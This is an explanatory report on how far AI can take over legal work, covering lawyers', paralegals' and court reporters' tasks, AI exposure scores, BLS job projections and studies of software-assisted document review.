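# How far AI can take over legal work: transcription, document drafting, advice and client contact

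## What legal workers do, and what "exposure to AI" means

Legal work consists of advising people and organizations about the law, representing them in disputes and negotiations, and preparing the documents this requires. In the United States, lawyers are responsible for most of it. Paralegals research and draft under lawyers' supervision, and court reporters make the official record of what people say in court or under oath. Artificial intelligence matters to all three occupations because they produce so much text. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a contract or a court filing, and speech-recognition software can turn a hearing into a transcript. Economists who rate occupations by how much of their work AI could do rank legal work high, but official forecasters expect lawyers to lose few jobs. The usual explanation for this gap is that AI handles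 the documents while people still deal with clients. Judging that explanation first requires knowing how legal workers spend their time.

### Lawyers, paralegals and court reporters

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists the tasks that make up each occupation. Its list for lawyers, available in full in West Virginia University's *Example Career*, has 22 entries. Two are plainly drafting tasks: preparing documents such as wills, leases and contracts, and preparing legal opinions and briefs (written arguments filed with a court). Five consist of reading and weighing law or records, such as studying statutes or working out how a case would probably end. Ten involve dealing with other people, such as interviewing witnesses, advising clients, negotiating, arguing in court or supervising assistants. The other five range from planning case strategy to managing the office.

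That sorting is rough, and another reader might move an entry or two, but drafting makes up little of the list. The list doesn't include hours, so it doesn't show how much of a lawyer's week drafting takes.

*Lawyers*, an occupational profile by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), describes two roles. As advocates, lawyers present evidence and argue for a client, in court or in settlement talks. As advisers, they explain a client's rights, obligations and options and suggest what to do. Lawyers held about 864,800 jobs in 2024, roughly half of them in legal services. They typically need a law degree and a state license. Most states forbid unlicensed people to give legal advice or represent others, an offense known as the unauthorized practice of law. New lawyers in a firm usually start as salaried associates, and some later become partners, who own part of the firm.

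Paralegals need no license. They held about 376,200 jobs in 2024, nearly three-quarters of them in legal services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. The task list in O*NET's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* overlaps heavily with the lawyers' list. Both include preparing briefs, wills and contracts, investigating facts, searching the law and meeting clients. The two occupations differ mostly in who is responsible for the work and who may give legal advice or argue cases. The Bureau describes paralegals as spending most of their time with clients and colleagues.

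Court reporters are a much smaller group, with about 17,700 jobs in 2024, including live captioners. They attend trials, hearings and depositions (sessions at which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial) and produce a word-for-word transcript. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* describes three methods. Some reporters type on a stenotype machine, whose key combinations stand for whole words; some repeat the speech into a covered microphone called a steno mask; and some run a digital recorder and take notes on who is speaking. Transcription is only part of the job. O*NET's *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners* rates the importance of tasks out of 100. Recording proceedings and providing transcripts score 100, but asking a speaker to clarify something inaudible scores 99, reading back earlier testimony 92 and swearing in witnesses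 89.

The median lawyer earned $159,670 a year in May 2025, the median court reporter $72,420 and the median paralegal $62,890, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Lawyers and paralegals can do much of the same drafting, so a client's bill depends partly on which of them does it.

### One dispute, from first meeting to hearing

Suppose a bakery owner pays a contractor for a new roof. The roof leaks, water ruins two ovens, and the contractor refuses to pay for them. This is an ordinary way for a civil lawsuit to begin.

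| Step | Who does what | What document results |
|---|---|---|
| First meeting | A paralegal schedules it. The lawyer asks what happened and what the owner wants: money, a sound roof, or a quick end to the matter. | Notes; an agreement to hire the lawyer |
| Gathering facts | A paralegal collects the contract, invoices, photographs and weather records. | A case file and a timeline |
| Research | An associate or paralegal looks up the law on defective building work and the deadline for suing. | A research memo |
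| Advice | The lawyer explains the odds, the cost and the alternatives. The owner decides. | Often none; sometimes a letter |
| Opening the case | An associate or paralegal drafts; the lawyer corrects and signs; the paralegal files. | A demand letter, then a complaint, which starts the lawsuit |
| Exchanging evidence | Each side hands over its files. Associates and paralegals read them for anything that matters, work known as document review. | A set of relevant documents |
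| Deposition | The lawyer questions the contractor. A court reporter swears the contractor in and records every word. | A transcript |
| Written argument | The contractor's lawyer asks the judge to throw out the claim, and the owner's lawyer responds. | A brief from each side |
| Settlement talks | The two lawyers bargain, and each client accepts or refuses. | Draft terms, sometimes a signed agreement |
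| Hearing | The lawyers argue, a paralegal handles the exhibits, a court reporter records, and the judge rules. | A transcript and the judge's order |

Nearly every row ends in a document. The exception is advice, which may not produce one, but what the lawyer and the owner decide there shapes every row below it. Two owners may have the same leak, the same contract and the same odds in court but need opposite advice, because one must reopen in two weeks and the other can wait two years. Advice fitted to one client's facts, aims and tolerance for risk is called bespoke advice.

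The tasks in the table also build on one another. The lawyer negotiating over the ovens does better knowing which of the contractor's emails is damaging, which someone learned by reading the file. Business deals follow a similar path without the judge and the court reporter. A lawyer finds out what the client wants, someone drafts a contract, the two sides negotiate the wording, and they sign.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

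Economists usually study how technology affects work by treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A new machine or program changes particular tasks, and the effect on the job depends on how the bundle changes. According to *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), David Autor and colleagues showed in 2003 that computers changed the demand for workers depending on how routine their tasks were, which explained why people with similar schooling could fare so differently. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later added that technology creates new tasks for people as well as taking old ones away.

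The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the opposing effects that result. In the bakery case, if software builds the timeline, the firm needs fewer paralegal hours for it (displacement). If lawsuits become cheaper as a result, more owners of leaking roofs may sue, and each needs advice (a productivity gain that raises demand). Someone may also have to check the software's timeline against the invoices, which nobody had to do before (a new task). Theory alone cannot establish which effect will be largest. A technology can also change an occupation's daily work without changing the number of jobs. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) gives the example of smartphones, which probably changed tasks in many workplaces but put few people out of work.

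Exposure here means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It is not a forecast of job losses, and it does not account for how tasks fit together. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of such measures, includes the objection that a score treating tasks as independent will misjudge which jobs are at risk, because AI tends to take over runs of neighboring steps. Standard scores also cannot show whether automation would remove a job's expert tasks or its simple ones.

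AI can change an exposed task through automation, where it does the task in place of a person, or augmentation, where it helps a person who still does it. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) makes the same distinction for translators of legal texts and argues that accountability in law calls for augmentation. In practice, the label depends on whose task we consider. Suppose the bakery's lawyer used to give the research memo to an associate and now asks an AI for a draft and corrects it. The AI helps the lawyer but replaces the associate on that task.

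Verification is a person's check of AI output before anyone relies on it or files it. Lawyers need it partly because language models hallucinate, meaning they present false material as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. How much time AI saves depends heavily on how long the check takes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models AI carrying out a chain of steps, with the worker needing only the skill to verify the end result; for many steps, checking takes less time than doing. A lawyer might then read a finished complaint without having seen the timeline or the memo behind it. But if checking one citation means reading the whole decision, much of the time saved is lost. A lawyer who checks only the complaint also doesn't gain the knowledge of the file that helps later in settlement talks.

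### The argument for a limited effect on jobs

In the official version of the argument, Machovec and colleagues say AI can make writing briefs and other documents much more efficient. Lawyers will still have to review the output in detail because it may contain errors or biases, and clients may prefer a person for services such as advice. Lawyers can spend the time they save on trial preparation and other work, and lower costs let firms offer more competitive prices.

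Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argued that automation complements labor as well as replacing it. In law, this means that a lawyer who can produce documents quickly and cheaply can advise more clients, so the lawyer's remaining hours become more valuable. Garicano, Li and Wu, in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, add that labor markets price jobs, not tasks, so the cost of separating a task from its job matters as much as what AI can do. Notes on this research from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance list some reasons tasks stay bundled, including that knowledge gained in one task can help with another. They use radiology as an example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but the specialty now hires in record numbers because radiologists also talk to patients, consult with surgeons and decide the hard cases.

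In its strongest form, the argument is that drafting and transcription are exposed, but a person must verify the results. Bespoke advice, negotiation and court appearances are not exposed, because they depend on what a particular client wants and on a person whom the client and the court can hold to account. The two kinds of work are hard to separate, since whoever gives the advice needs to know the file. Cheaper documents therefore make lawyers more productive and bring in more clients, and the effect on legal jobs stays small.

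There are three main replies. Each attacks a different step, so any one of them could succeed while the others fail.

**AI may come to do the protected tasks too.** Document work and advice overlap. Estimating how a case will end, which is central to the advice to the bakery owner, consists largely of reading past decisions, and lawyers conduct many negotiations by exchanging marked-up drafts. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, start from the premise that AI can increasingly perform professional tasks from start to finish.

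Legal experts interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) wanted people to remain responsible for client trust, goal-setting, trade-offs and final authorship. Some of their reasons concerned what AI does badly, such as catching nuance in a judge's opinion. Others had nothing to do with ability. One participant described justice as a relationship and not a transaction, and another cited European rules that require human control. A few would let AI do any task as long as a person supervised it. Better software can weaken the reasons based on ability, but rules and preferences change independently of it. Task lists also cannot show whether clients would tell a machine the things that a good lawyer draws out in the first meeting.

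**The exposed tasks may be most of the paid hours.** Most law firms bill by the hour. If drafting and document review fill most of the hours on the bakery owner's bill, the firm could keep every protected task and still need far fewer people, unless cheaper service brings in enough new work. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* raises the same question about work in general: when does the part that AI leaves over grow into a better job, and when does the job shrink and go to fewer people? *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes how a job can disappear entirely when the remaining human tasks become too few or too intermittent to sustain a dedicated role.

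The strong bundle does not protect all legal workers equally. In the model of *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, bundling can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. In a law firm, the top job is the lawyer's, and the less expert role may be a paralegal's or a junior associate's. The argument therefore supports the claim that few lawyers will lose their jobs much better than the claim that few legal workers will.

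Clients may stop wanting a person to do their legal work even if AI never gives good advice, because they may settle for a good document. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, people describe using AI to write their own demand letters, court filings and settlement agreements.

Zhang and colleagues turn the choice into a small model. Someone with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Let *v* be what the claim is worth if it succeeds. Hiring a lawyer gives a chance π_L of success and costs *p*. Going alone gives a lower chance π_S and costs *d* in drafting effort, of which AI removes a fraction *a*. Dropping the claim yields nothing. The three payoffs are therefore

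- hire a lawyer: π_L·v − p
- go alone: π_S·v − (1 − a)·d
- drop the claim: 0

and people go alone when *v* lies between (1 − a)·d / π_S and (p − (1 − a)·d) / (π_L − π_S).

In an invented example, a lawyer costs $3,000 and wins 80% of the time, while a person alone wins 50% of the time and spends $1,000 worth of effort on the paperwork. Without AI, people go alone with claims worth between $2,000 and about $6,700. If AI removes 60% of the drafting effort, the range widens to between $800 and about $8,700. Lawyers lose the clients with claims between about $6,700 and $8,700, but none with claims between $800 and $2,000, because those people would otherwise have dropped their claims. The number of people who go alone therefore rises by more than the number of lawyers' clients falls. The model holds the chances of winning fixed, so AI only reduces drafting effort. The range would widen further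 at both ends if AI also helped people win on their own, and would narrow if AI filled their filings with invented cases.

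## Exposure scores and official job forecasts for legal occupations

Researchers who score occupations for exposure to AI rate about half of lawyers' work as exposed, yet BLS forecasts a slight increase in the number of lawyers by the mid-2030s. Both can be right, because exposure scores don't forecast job losses. Both figures also depend on choices about definitions, weights and dates, which matter a good deal for legal work.

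### Scoring a job task by task

Many recent scores go back to one rule, which Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock set out in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, start from it too. A rater takes each task that O*NET lists for an occupation and judges whether a large language model could make it at least twice as fast. The task then scores

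- 1 if the model could do this alone,
- 0.5 if the model would need extra software built around it,
- 0 otherwise.

The average of the task scores is the occupation's score.

The duties that BLS lists for lawyers supply five tasks for a worked example. The scores and hours in this table are illustrative.

| Task | Score | Reason | Hours in the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare a contract, will or lawsuit | 1 | A model can write the draft from a description of the facts and terms. | 8 |
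| Interpret a new regulation for a business | 1 | The regulation and the explanation are both text. | 2 |
| Research rulings that bear on a dispute | 0.5 | The model needs a searchable collection of rulings, or it may invent some. | 8 |
| Advise a client on what to do | 0.5 | Software that has the whole file could do much of the preparation. | 12 |
| Present the client's case at a hearing | 0 | A lawyer has to appear and answer the judge. | 10 |

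The five scores add up to 3, so this lawyer's exposure is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Advice is the hardest task to score. A rater who thinks the conversation with the client takes most of the time would score advice 0, and the lawyer's exposure would drop to 50%.

Eloundou and colleagues published six versions of their score, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three use ratings by people who know language models well, and three use ratings by GPT-4. Within each set, a task that needs added software counts for nothing, half or the full amount, depending on the version. For the five tasks above, these versions give scores of 40%, 60% and 80%, respectively.

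Scores also depend on whether AI cuts the time a task takes by at least half. Suppose a brief takes ten hours to write, and an AI produces a draft in minutes. If the lawyer spends six hours checking it, the work takes about 40% less time and the task scores 0. If checking takes four hours, the task scores 1. Raters have to guess the checking time, which can move a drafting task from one end of the scale to the other. Because the highest score is 1, a task that AI makes twice as fast scores the same as one it makes fifty times as fast.

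### Scores for legal work

Singulariki, a website that republishes the human-rated Eloundou exposure scores, lists lawyers at 48%, paralegals at 45% and title examiners, who search property records, at 55%. This version of the scores gives half weight to tasks that need added software. A score of 48% can therefore mean that a chatbot alone halves the time on about half the tasks, or that it does so on none of them but nearly all would go twice as fast with the right legal software. Companies now sell law firms such AI tools for contract review, research and the exchange of evidence before trial, according to Machovec and colleagues.

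The most widely quoted figure for law, 44% of tasks, comes from a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate. Machovec and colleagues quote it second-hand, ranking the legal profession second for exposure and calling the tasks "susceptible to automation." That wording is stronger than the Eloundou rule, which counts any task that AI could speed up enough, whether or not a person finishes it. The 44% also covers the whole profession, so it doesn't distinguish lawyers from support staff. The three figures lie within four points of each other, but they count different things, and one change of weighting in the worked example moved a score by 20 points.

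Lawyers have slightly higher Eloundou exposure scores than paralegals, yet BLS forecasts that lawyer jobs will grow and paralegal jobs will hardly grow. Its reasons for treating the two occupations differently have little to do with the share of tasks that AI could speed up.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built an earlier kind of measure, one of five that the think tank EIG (2025) uses. BLS explains that they started from the abilities a job requires and asked survey respondents whether ten applications of AI related to those abilities. The argument that AI will have a limited effect on lawyers depends on treating document work as exposed and client contact as safe. A measure based on abilities can hardly separate the two, because drafting a contract and explaining it to a client both require understanding and using language.

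Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure measure counts only tasks that people already use AI for at work. A task qualifies only if AI could speed it up under the Eloundou rule and it appears often enough in work-related traffic to Claude, Anthropic's model. Automated use gets full weight and augmented use gets half. The researchers then average across an occupation's tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it.

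For the 40-hour week in the table, weighting the Eloundou scores by hours gives 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, because the lawyer spends so much time in hearings and with clients. If people at work often hand contract drafting to Claude outright, often use it as a helper in legal research, and use it too rarely for the other three tasks to count, drafting contributes its full 8 hours and research half of its 8. Observed exposure is then 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. Scores for the same week range from 30% to 80%, depending on the calculation.

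Fortune (2026) reports from the Anthropic study that AI could in theory cover most tasks in legal work, as in business, management and computing, but that actual use in most sectors is a fraction of that. For computer and mathematical occupations, where people use Claude heavily, Anthropic puts theoretical coverage at 94% and observed coverage at 33%. It says AI still can't do some legal work, such as representing clients in court. For tasks AI could do in theory, it suggests that use may lag because of model limits, legal constraints, the need for particular software and the need for human verification, among other reasons. Better models would remove the limits on ability but not the legal constraints. Outside law, for example, authorizing drug refills scores a full 1 under the Eloundou rule but never appeared in Claude's traffic.

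Observed exposure can be too low for lawyers, because it leaves out every AI product that runs on another company's model. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, argues that scores from Claude's logs probably understate how far AI reaches into occupations, and treats them as a lower bound. The measure can also be too high because, as BLS points out, measures of this kind match conversations to tasks without observing who is typing. If a property manager drafts a lease with Claude at work, the conversation may count toward the exposure of lawyers, although no lawyer took part. This matters more for law than for most fields, since many people need legal documents and few of them are lawyers. Such a lease arguably matters more to a lawyer worried about losing clients than law firms' own use of AI does, but it isn't evidence that law firms have adopted AI.

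Apollo also finds that studies disagree more about occupations with higher average scores. This disagreement may matter little for a study that compares groups of occupations. EIG, for example, got consistent results in its labor market analyses with all five measures it tried. The disagreement matters more to anyone who wants a figure for one occupation, such as the share of a paralegal's work that AI could do.

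### The four BLS exposure categories

In August 2026, BLS published its own classification, which sorts occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The classification combines five existing measures, three of what AI could do and two of what people use it for.

| Measure | What it links to AI | Who or what judged the link | Date of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Abilities a job requires | Survey respondents | 2020 |
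| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | Experts on language models; GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
| Anthropic | Tasks, through use of Claude | Claude | 2025 for usage, 2023 for task ratings |
| Microsoft | Work activities, through use of its Copilot assistant | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 | Mostly 2024 |

Because the measures use different scales, BLS first replaced each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that scored lower. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. For example, an occupation with ranks of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.70 on the theoretical measures and 0.50 and 0.80 on the usage measures would have medians of 0.75 and 0.65. A clustering algorithm then grouped all 831 occupations by the similarity of their pairs of medians.

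One odd rating among the three theoretical measures has little influence on their median. The median of the two usage measures is their average, so an oddity in the use of Claude or Copilot shifts the result by half its size. Ranks were missing for 211 of the 4,155 combinations of occupation and source, and BLS estimated them from the other sources and the occupation's broad group.

Because the categories are relative, they don't reflect progress that affects every occupation equally, such as new models that double every score. The categories also don't distinguish automation from augmentation. BLS acknowledges that all five sources treat a job as a set of independent parts, so none of them measures how much a lawyer's advice depends on knowing the file.

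The three theoretical measures assume AI no newer than mid-2023, so half of the calculation for an occupation still rests on ratings of what AI could do more than three years ago. Some of those ratings are now too low. The 2023 raters gave some legal tasks 0.5 because they needed software that nobody had yet built. If a company now sells that software, the task would rate a 1. In the worked example, updating every such task raises the score from 60% to 80%. The categories fit court reporters less well than lawyers because most of the five sources concentrate on language models, while the technology that matters most to court reporters is speech recognition.

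According to TechInformed, 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, fall into the highest category, "very high" exposure. BLS job forecasts vary within this category. BLS expects jobs for customer service representatives to fall by 5% by 2035 and jobs for web developers to grow by nearly 4%.

### Forecasts for lawyers and paralegals

BLS instead forecasts jobs by projecting the labor force and the economy, then employment in each industry, and then the mix of occupations within each industry. When its staff expect a lasting change in the need for an occupation, such as software that reduces the need for typists, they raise or lower that occupation's share of jobs. AI affects the forecasts for legal occupations mainly through these adjustments.

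The forecasts for 2023–33 and 2024–34 compare as follows.

| Occupation | 2023–33 | 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 859,000 to 903,300 (+5.2%) | 864,800 to 900,700 (+4%) |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 366,200 to 370,500 (+1.2%) | 376,200 to 376,800 (+0.2%) |
| All legal occupations | 1,394,400 to 1,446,200 (+3.7%) | 1,418,200 to 1,456,500 (+2.7%) |
| All occupations | 167.8 million to 174.6 million (+4.0%) | 170.0 million to 175.2 million (+3.1%) |

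BLS's projected growth rates for lawyers and paralegals both fell by about a percentage point from one edition to the next, as did the rate for all occupations. In both editions, employment is projected to grow about one point faster for lawyers than for the whole workforce, and nearly three points slower for paralegals. The lower rates for the legal occupations therefore don't suggest that BLS became more pessimistic about AI's effect on them.

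For 2023–33, Machovec and colleagues expected generative AI to affect paralegals more than any other legal occupation. For lawyers, they argued that AI tools could not supply legal context the way a person can, so people would still have to resolve ambiguities and make sure a document captures what its parties intended. They added that AI output would need to be checked for errors and that clients might prefer a person. They still expected modest productivity gains for lawyers, and gave these as the reason projected growth was slower than in the previous two editions.

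Some of these reasons are likely to last longer than others. The points about errors and missing context concern the tools of the time, since BLS finished that edition with information available in June 2024, and better models weaken them. Clients' preferences don't depend on model quality in the same way, though the case study says only that clients *may* prefer a person and offers no measurement. The need for a lawyer to review AI output shows that lawyers will still have work, but not how many lawyers that work requires. If reviewing a contract takes a third of the time that writing it took, lawyers' hours could fall sharply even if they review every contract.

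What closes the gap in the forecast is demand. Suppose AI saves a fraction *s* of the lawyer hours needed for a given amount of legal service, and the amount of service that clients buy grows by a fraction *g*. If each lawyer works as many hours as before, the number of lawyers changes by

(1 + g) × (1 − s) − 1.

For the number of lawyers to grow by 5.2% while AI saves 10% of the hours, clients must buy about 17% more legal service over the decade. If AI saves 20%, they must buy about 31% more. With a 10% saving, demand must rise by 11% just to keep the number of lawyers constant. Machovec and colleagues mention lower prices and continued demand, but they don't estimate how much more legal service clients would buy at those prices. The growth they expect therefore depends on AI saving only a small share of hours, on strong demand, or on both.

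The same case study projected that jobs in the legal services industry would grow by only 1.6% by 2033, while jobs for lawyers would grow by 5.2%. More than half of all lawyers work in that industry. Unless nearly all the growth comes from lawyers employed elsewhere, such as in government or companies' legal departments, lawyers would make up a larger share of law firms' staff. The official forecast thus already includes some of the shift that would be expected if AI reduced the need for support staff but not for lawyers.

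In its 2024–34 projections, BLS lowers paralegals' share of jobs in all industries because software, including AI, increasingly does their research and document preparation. It lists no such adjustment for lawyers. BLS says AI helps paralegals with contract review, the exchange of evidence and research. It also projects 5.8% fewer legal secretaries. Its outlook for lawyers doesn't mention AI by name, but says that some routine work may go to software or low-cost providers. It also expects price competition to make firms rethink how they staff projects.

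Lawyers and paralegals both do research and draft documents, so it is odd that BLS adjusts only the paralegal forecast for software that does the same work. BLS probably expects lawyers to move the hours they save into other work, while paralegals, who have no law license, have less other work they can do. That is a reasonable guess about how firms behave, but it means the lawyers' 4% is mostly a continuation of past trends and shouldn't count as an independent finding that AI will have little effect on them.

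Such a judgment can change quickly, as it did for database administrators, who maintain companies' data systems. In the 2023–33 case study, Machovec and colleagues acknowledged that AI could do many of their tasks but argued that strong demand would outweigh this, and projected growth of 8.2%. In the 2024–34 table of adjustments, BLS lowers the occupation's share of jobs on the grounds that software and other workers are taking over its tasks. The number of database administrators can still grow while their share of all jobs falls. But the argument for lawyers is the same one that BLS made for database administrators, that AI can do much of the work and demand will make up for it.

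In its 2025–35 projections, released on August 27, 2026, BLS projects that legal occupations as a group will grow about as fast as the average, which its *Employment Projections* (2026) puts at 3.5%, and will have about 82,600 openings a year. Most such openings replace people who leave. For lawyers in 2024–34, BLS projected 31,500 openings a year but a net gain of only about 3,600 a year, so roughly nine openings in ten would come from lawyers who retire or change occupation. Firms could shrink without dismissing anyone by filling fewer of those openings, which would leave fewer jobs for new graduates.

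BLS's fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, released with the new edition, lists legal services among the areas where the agency's AI-related changes are concentrated. BLS says that not all of these changes are new, and that in some cases it adjusted or removed factors from earlier editions. The group's average growth therefore does not show whether BLS now expects AI to have more or less effect on legal work than it did a year ago.

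### The assumption that technology moves at its past pace

All these forecasts assume that technology will change work about as fast as it has before. BLS says that if technology advances much faster than it has historically, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results." BLS also assumes full employment in the final year, so the projected number of jobs in the whole economy follows from the projected number of workers. The projections therefore could not show mass unemployment from AI, even if BLS staff considered it likely.

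If productivity growth sped up equally in every industry, the job projections would stay the same, and the same number of people would produce more. Differences between industries could change the projections, but BLS says it has no data on which to base such differences and that guessing would be highly speculative. This matters for law because, if the exposure scores are even roughly right, AI can speed up legal work more than most other work. BLS leaves out such effects until it has convincing evidence.

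By 2026, AI's capabilities have clearly grown faster than in the past. The case study is based on tools from mid-2024, and the theoretical scores are based on tools from 2023 or earlier. Since then, developers have moved from chatbots that answer a question to agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. BLS included agentic AI in the research for its latest projections. Estimates that score finding rulings, writing a memo and drafting a complaint as separate tasks are less reliable when one system can do all three in sequence.

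BLS's assumption is about how fast jobs change, which depends on more than AI's capability. The main argument for it is that employers and workers need time to work out how to use a new technology, and the gap between 94% and 33% in computing, where workers took up AI early, supports that view. Law has further constraints, including licensing rules and lawyers' responsibility for what they file. Some of the delay in adoption is shorter than it used to be, though. Firms often had to reorganize their files to use earlier kinds of legal software, whereas an associate can paste a draft into a chatbot immediately.

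BLS also forecasts steep declines for some occupations. TechInformed lists its projections to 2035 of 34% fewer word processors and typists and 26% fewer data entry keyers, partly because of AI or machine learning. For medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' recordings into text, BLS projected a 4.9% decline for 2024–34 and gave speech recognition as the reason. Its flat forecast for paralegals therefore reflects its judgment of the evidence on paralegals, and its method would allow a fall if that evidence changed. But BLS assumes that change will continue at its past pace unless there is evidence otherwise, and in a field that changes this quickly, that evidence may arrive only after the jobs have gone.

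### How past forecasts turned out

Machovec and colleagues describe two past cases that support different conclusions. In one, many people in the 2010s expected self-driving trucks, but BLS judged their effect too uncertain to include in its forecasts. The number of heavy-truck drivers then grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. BLS expected delay partly because of regulation and public safety, and both have close parallels in law.

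BLS did adjust its forecast for workers who developed photographs. Digital cameras were already replacing film, and it projected that employment would fall 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. Employment fell about 67%, from 86,300 jobs to 28,800, nearly three times the projected decline. A firm that could use a digital camera had little reason to keep a film lab, and no client insisted that a person develop the pictures. Whether paralegals' work resembles trucking or photo processing depends on how much of it clients and courts insist on having a person do, which BLS's method can't measure.

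An unusual event can make even a forecast for the whole economy badly wrong. In *Employment by occupation*, BLS projected that total employment would grow from 143.1 million jobs in 2010 to 163.5 million in 2020. Its later figures, from a slightly different series, show 162.8 million jobs in 2019 and 153.5 million in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The projection was close until the pandemic, a shock that BLS did not try to anticipate, and a sudden jump in what AI can do would be another such shock.

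Anthropic says that BLS's occupational forecasts have been right about direction but little more accurate than extending past trends in a straight line. If so, the forecast for lawyers mainly reflects the profession's past growth. Predictions of disruption have been no more reliable. Anthropic cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad, yet ten years later most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

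The researchers also compared BLS's 2024–34 forecasts with their own measure of observed exposure, which reflects what people already do with AI. For every ten points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. They found no relationship using only the Eloundou scores, which estimate what AI could do. The weak link with observed exposure is better evidence of how BLS makes its forecasts than of whether they will come true, since BLS staff and Claude users may be responding to the same visible trends.

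The first results for legal occupations are mixed. Between the two editions, BLS's count of paralegals rose by 10,000 in one year, from 366,200 to 376,200. That is more than twice the growth it had projected for the whole decade to 2033, and the 2024 count already exceeded the 2033 forecast. A one-year change in survey-based figures is weak evidence and may reflect noise as much as hiring. But a change this large shows that the difference between 1.2% and 0.2% growth over ten years is too small to support much of a conclusion.

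Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations BLS had flagged as vulnerable to AI, with about 10 million jobs in total, fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and certain kinds of secretaries and salespeople led the losses. This one-point gap is much wider than the one forecast for paralegals, who would fall behind the whole workforce by only about 0.3 points a year. But BLS had already projected declines for customer service representatives and most kinds of secretaries, so the figures support its choice of vulnerable occupations but don't yet show whether it is right about how fast they will lose jobs.

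## Document review and the count of lawyers' hours

Software took over part of lawyers' document work long before chatbots, and people forecast mass job losses then too. Once companies kept their records electronically, a single lawsuit could involve more documents than anyone could afford to read, so lawyers began using programs to choose which ones a person would read. Researchers have since measured how well these programs work, and two researchers used law firms' bills to estimate how many hours such tools could save.

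### Sorting files with a trained program

When the two sides exchange evidence, the bakery owner might ask for every email in which the contractor discusses the roof. Early programs searched for keywords, which are a poor guide to meaning. A search for "automobile" misses a file that uses only the word "vehicle," and a search for "chip" returns files about computers, paint and chocolate (Remus and Levy, 2017, *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*).

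Later programs, known as predictive coding or technology-assisted review, learn from examples:

1. Lawyers who know the case label a sample of documents as relevant or not.
2. The program fits a statistical model that links those labels to features of the text, such as words, short phrases and groups of words that tend to occur together.
3. The model gives every remaining document a probability of being relevant and ranks them.
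4. Lawyers read the documents at the top and label them, and the program updates its model. They stop when the highest-ranked unread documents no longer look relevant.

People never see most of the collection. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the program misses and what people would have missed. Recall is the share of relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it picks that are relevant. If a collection holds 100 relevant documents and a reviewer picks 80 documents, of which 60 are relevant, recall is 60% and precision is 75%.

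Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared the two approaches on 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The documents came from a government-sponsored competition in which teams answered mock requests, such as one for everything about shredding documents and another about gambling on football. Law students and professional reviewers labeled samples for the same requests, and a senior lawyer settled disputed labels. These are the averages over five requests:

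| | Software-assisted teams | People reading without ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| Share of the collection a person reads | 1.9% | 100% (results estimated from samples) |

The gap in precision is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap in recall was not statistically significant. Results varied by request. The professional reviewers did as well as the software on football gambling, but found only a quarter of the relevant documents on the company's financial forecasts. Many of their mistakes were simple. Of 211 relevant documents that reviewers missed on two of the requests, Grossman and Cormack judged that 65% were relevant under any reasonable reading, including an email asking a colleague to pay his fantasy football dues.

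The comparison favors software in one respect, because Grossman and Cormack picked the two of eleven competing teams they thought most likely to beat human reviewers, and Cormack had worked on one of them. Their result therefore shows what well-run software could do in 2009, which may be better than what an ordinary law firm got from it. But human reviewers are also inconsistent, which makes them easier to beat. In an earlier study they describe, two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents and agreed on only 28% of those that at least one team marked relevant.

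Cormack's team spent about 118 hours on four requests, or roughly 30 hours each. Reading the whole collection once at the team's fastest pace, 20 documents a minute, would have taken about 700 hours.

Courts accepted the method quickly. In 2012 a federal judge in New York approved it for suitable cases in *Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* lists the opinion among those citing their study. Without that ruling, lawyers who left 98% of the files unread would have risked a dispute over whether they had met their obligations. The software company CloudNine quotes a later report on the same competition, which found that several teams reached recall about as high as anyone could reliably measure while reading only a fraction of the files.

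### The job losses that people predicted in 2011

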